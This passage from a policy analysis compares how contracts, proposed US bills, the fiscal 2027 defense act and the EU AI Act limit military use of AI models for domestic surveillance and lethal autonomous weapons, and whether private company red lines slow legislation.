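The agency would report to the armed services and intelligence committees on how it uses the model, how it interprets the limits and whether the company has objected. The contract should also let the company's cleared staff report a suspected breach to those committees, since secrecy rules may stop them from telling their own managers. Plummer suggests requiring companies to document the intended uses of an AI system before the military puts it into operation. Legislators could use that list to approve or forbid specific uses.

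### Where the three could agree

People on all three sides have reason to want published terms, good logs and a promise that nobody will cut off a model mid-operation. They may also nearly agree on lethal force. In a letter asking Congress to limit autonomous weapons, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited Vice President JD Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands.

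The two sides could also agree on technical safeguards. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wants Congress to set the limits and the Pentagon to keep final authority over lawful use. But in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) also argues that safeguards built into a model can back up the Pentagon's own checks, just as other high-risk industries use layers of protection.

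The three contracts set different defaults for a use that Congress has never addressed, such as having a model search purchased records. An any-lawful-use clause lets the agency go ahead until Congress prohibits it. Of the other two contracts, one bars the use for as long as the contract lasts, and the other bars it until Congress approves it.

The contract's default determines who has to go to Congress. If the contract permits a use, opponents must get a bill through both chambers and past a possible veto, and they may not know about the use. If the contract forbids it, the Pentagon has to ask Congress, which it already does with a long list of other requests every year. This is a good reason to start by forbidding a few serious uses, with a procedure for emergencies. It doesn't justify forbidding many uses, because Congress can't review every task officials might give a model.

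### What Congress has proposed

Before the dispute became public, Congress mostly asked for information. President Trump signed the defense act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). Section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, and Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track things like the safety and fairness of its AI, according to Lawfare. The act also set up a steering committee on AI but gave it no staff or budget, LawAI notes.

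The 2026 bills go further, and three of them cover both of Anthropic's subjects. Slotkin's bill relies on prohibitions. Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* combines prohibitions with a system of reviews. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* relies more on approval by senior officials.

| Sponsor | Surveillance in the United States | Lethal autonomous weapons | Room for exceptions |
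|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Banned without an individualized legal basis | Banned without appropriate human judgment and supervision | Waivers for weapons, for up to a year at a time |
| Coons and Reed | Warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling and targeting banned | Banned without appropriate human judgment | Some supervised systems that the secretary finds safer, if Congress does not object |
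| Gillibrand | A high-consequence use that needs senior approval | A high-consequence use that needs senior approval | Later notice to Congress if disclosure would harm security |

Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and Senator Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, according to Just Security. Kelly and Republican Senator Tom Cotton also want the Pentagon to study how AI affects its users' skills. Someone who can no longer judge a target without software is less able to catch the software's mistakes.

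**Slotkin's surveillance ban.** This part of the bill goes beyond current law, because almost nothing now stops the Pentagon from having a model search lawfully purchased data for a legitimate mission. Senator Slotkin's office (2026), in its summary *AI Guardrails Act*, describes it as reinforcing existing protections. That modest description may help win votes, but Pentagon lawyers could later cite it to argue for reading the ban narrowly.

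The bill would probably forbid both searches of the 50 million files, the one that ranks likely protesters and the one that looks for foreign agents. But it provides no penalty, no right for citizens to sue and no audit of surveillance, so a violation could stay secret. A contract that made any violation of the statute a breach would therefore still be useful. The bill also covers only the Pentagon, so it would not stop the FBI from running the same searches.

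Congress has also considered a bill that would regulate the purchase of data instead of its analysis. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed in 2024, dealt with data from brokers and would have covered more agencies than Slotkin's bill, but it would have done little about analysis of data they already held. Slotkin's bill would let the Pentagon keep buying data and have people read it, as long as no AI profiled anyone without a reason specific to that person. A legislature that wanted to close both gaps would need both rules.

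Slotkin's bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to comply with the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI says its contract preserves that version. It is doubtful that the contract does, but a statute clearly could. The Pentagon could still revise the directive, but it would also have to follow the 2023 version until Congress changed the law.

The secretary could waive the weapons rule only by personally certifying that extraordinary national security circumstances required it and that the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Some early systems would not have met that standard. Just Security reports that in early tests, the Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts.

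Even a system with a lower error rate than human operators could cause more wrongful strikes in total. Maven reportedly let the military process about ten times as many targets as before. Suppose people handle 100 targets a day and get two wrong. A system with half that error rate that handles 1,000 a day would get ten wrong. A limit on error rates therefore needs to be paired with a rule on pace. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills deals with the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks.

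### The defense act for fiscal 2027

Any of these limits would most likely become law through the annual defense act, because Congress passes one every year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version based largely on the Coons-Reed bill. Responsible Statecraft reports that Slotkin saw the limits' inclusion in the committee's base text as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

The committee's Section 1647 would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also ban certain domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgment. Unlike Slotkin's bill, it has no waiver. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called the undefined word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill a loophole, a complaint the committee's text partly addresses. According to the Arms Control Association, the text would require that operators be able to supervise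 and stop a weapon, and that the system record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Section 1647 also covers AI used in targeting, including tools that Anthropic's red line on fully autonomous weapons may have missed. It would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, whereas a promise to Anthropic could not have governed the Pentagon's use of xAI's Grok. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration in June that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets within 96 hours of the Iran war.

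The committee's text has two weaknesses. The Arms Control Association finds it less specific than the other Democratic proposals on domestic surveillance, where existing law has its largest gap. The text also assigns weapons testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House passed a less demanding version on 22 July. Its Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, as Trump had already ordered, and extend it to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Section 1502 would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Pentagon would write most of the limits itself, so it could loosen them later.

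On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiators' compromise between the two versions. This text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also contains the year's intelligence authorization act. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, so none of the proposed limits was law on that date, and it is unclear how many will survive. If Section 1647 became law unchanged, an any-lawful-use clause would immediately permit less than it does now.

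### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the binding prohibitions that American law lacks, but they mostly cover civilian government. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Authorities may not score people on their social behavior or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. They may use live facial recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding an abducted person or stopping a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

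Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and their governments resist giving up that power.

Suppose a European police force used a model to rank residents by how likely they were to protest, then stopped the people at the top of the list from traveling. The ban on social scoring in Article 5 of the EU AI Act would probably apply. If a defense intelligence agency built the same list purely for national security, the Act would not apply, although national law and human rights law would. The Act excludes only systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it covers a military system once police use it for ordinary law enforcement.

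The EU AI Act places its strongest limits on agencies like the FBI and doesn't cover agencies like the Pentagon. The American bills cover only the Pentagon. Article 5 of the Act closely matches OpenAI's red line against social credit scoring. Neither of Anthropic's red lines has a close counterpart in the Act when the buyer is a defense ministry, so a company selling to one would face the same choice between relying on national law and setting limits in the contract.

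Binding AI rules are unusual outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Prohibitions on what someone does with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until harm occurs.

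### Do private limits weaken the pressure for law?

Gantt warns that private red lines can reduce the demand for legislation, both by reassuring people and by taking effect without the public noticing and reacting. These mechanisms work in different circumstances, because a contract can falsely reassure only people who have heard of it.

The two defense acts offer a rough test. Congress passed the fiscal 2026 act while Anthropic's limits were quietly in force, and its main provisions on military AI required oversight and reporting. The break became public in February, and by 11 March Schiff was drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). By mid-June a Republican-led Senate committee had approved prohibitions on both. The office of Senator Coons (2026) linked the Coons-Reed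 bill to the dispute by condemning threats against companies "when they balk at demands to perform illegal acts".

The fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon very probably sped up this legislation, but the Maduro raid and the war with Iran also drew attention to military AI, and members of both parties had sought a ban on AI-launched nuclear weapons since 2023. Gantt concedes that the standoff "produced a spectacle" instead of suppressing attention. His argument is about what would have happened if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, which nobody can observe. But no public evidence shows that any legislator held back a bill because of a company's contract.

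Anthropic's red lines may also have given legislators a starting point. The Senate committee's text covers both subjects and adds nuclear weapons. But it did not simply copy the company's position, since on weapons it adopted the Pentagon's phrase about "appropriate" human judgment. This suggests that published, temporary limits are more likely to encourage legislation than to replace it. Gantt's warning applies much better to secret limits with no end date.

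Anthropic called for legislation in June 2026, after the government restricted access to two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government used existing export control rules to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from all users, Just Security reports. Gantt quotes the company as saying that such limits belonged in "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

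Gantt takes this as a sign that Anthropic agrees with him about public law. That goes too far, because the company was asking for rules on when the government may restrict a private product, not on what the government may do with a product it buys. Still, having asked for a public process before officials limit its models, Anthropic can't easily dismiss officials who want one before a company limits how they use AI. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon was free to reject its terms and buy elsewhere, whereas Anthropic had to obey the export order.

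The June episode also shows that old law does not always lag behind AI. Officials applied existing export rules to the newest models without waiting for Congress. The executive branch can by itself extend a broad power granted by an old law to a new technology, but extending an old law's limits on the government usually takes a court or a new statute.
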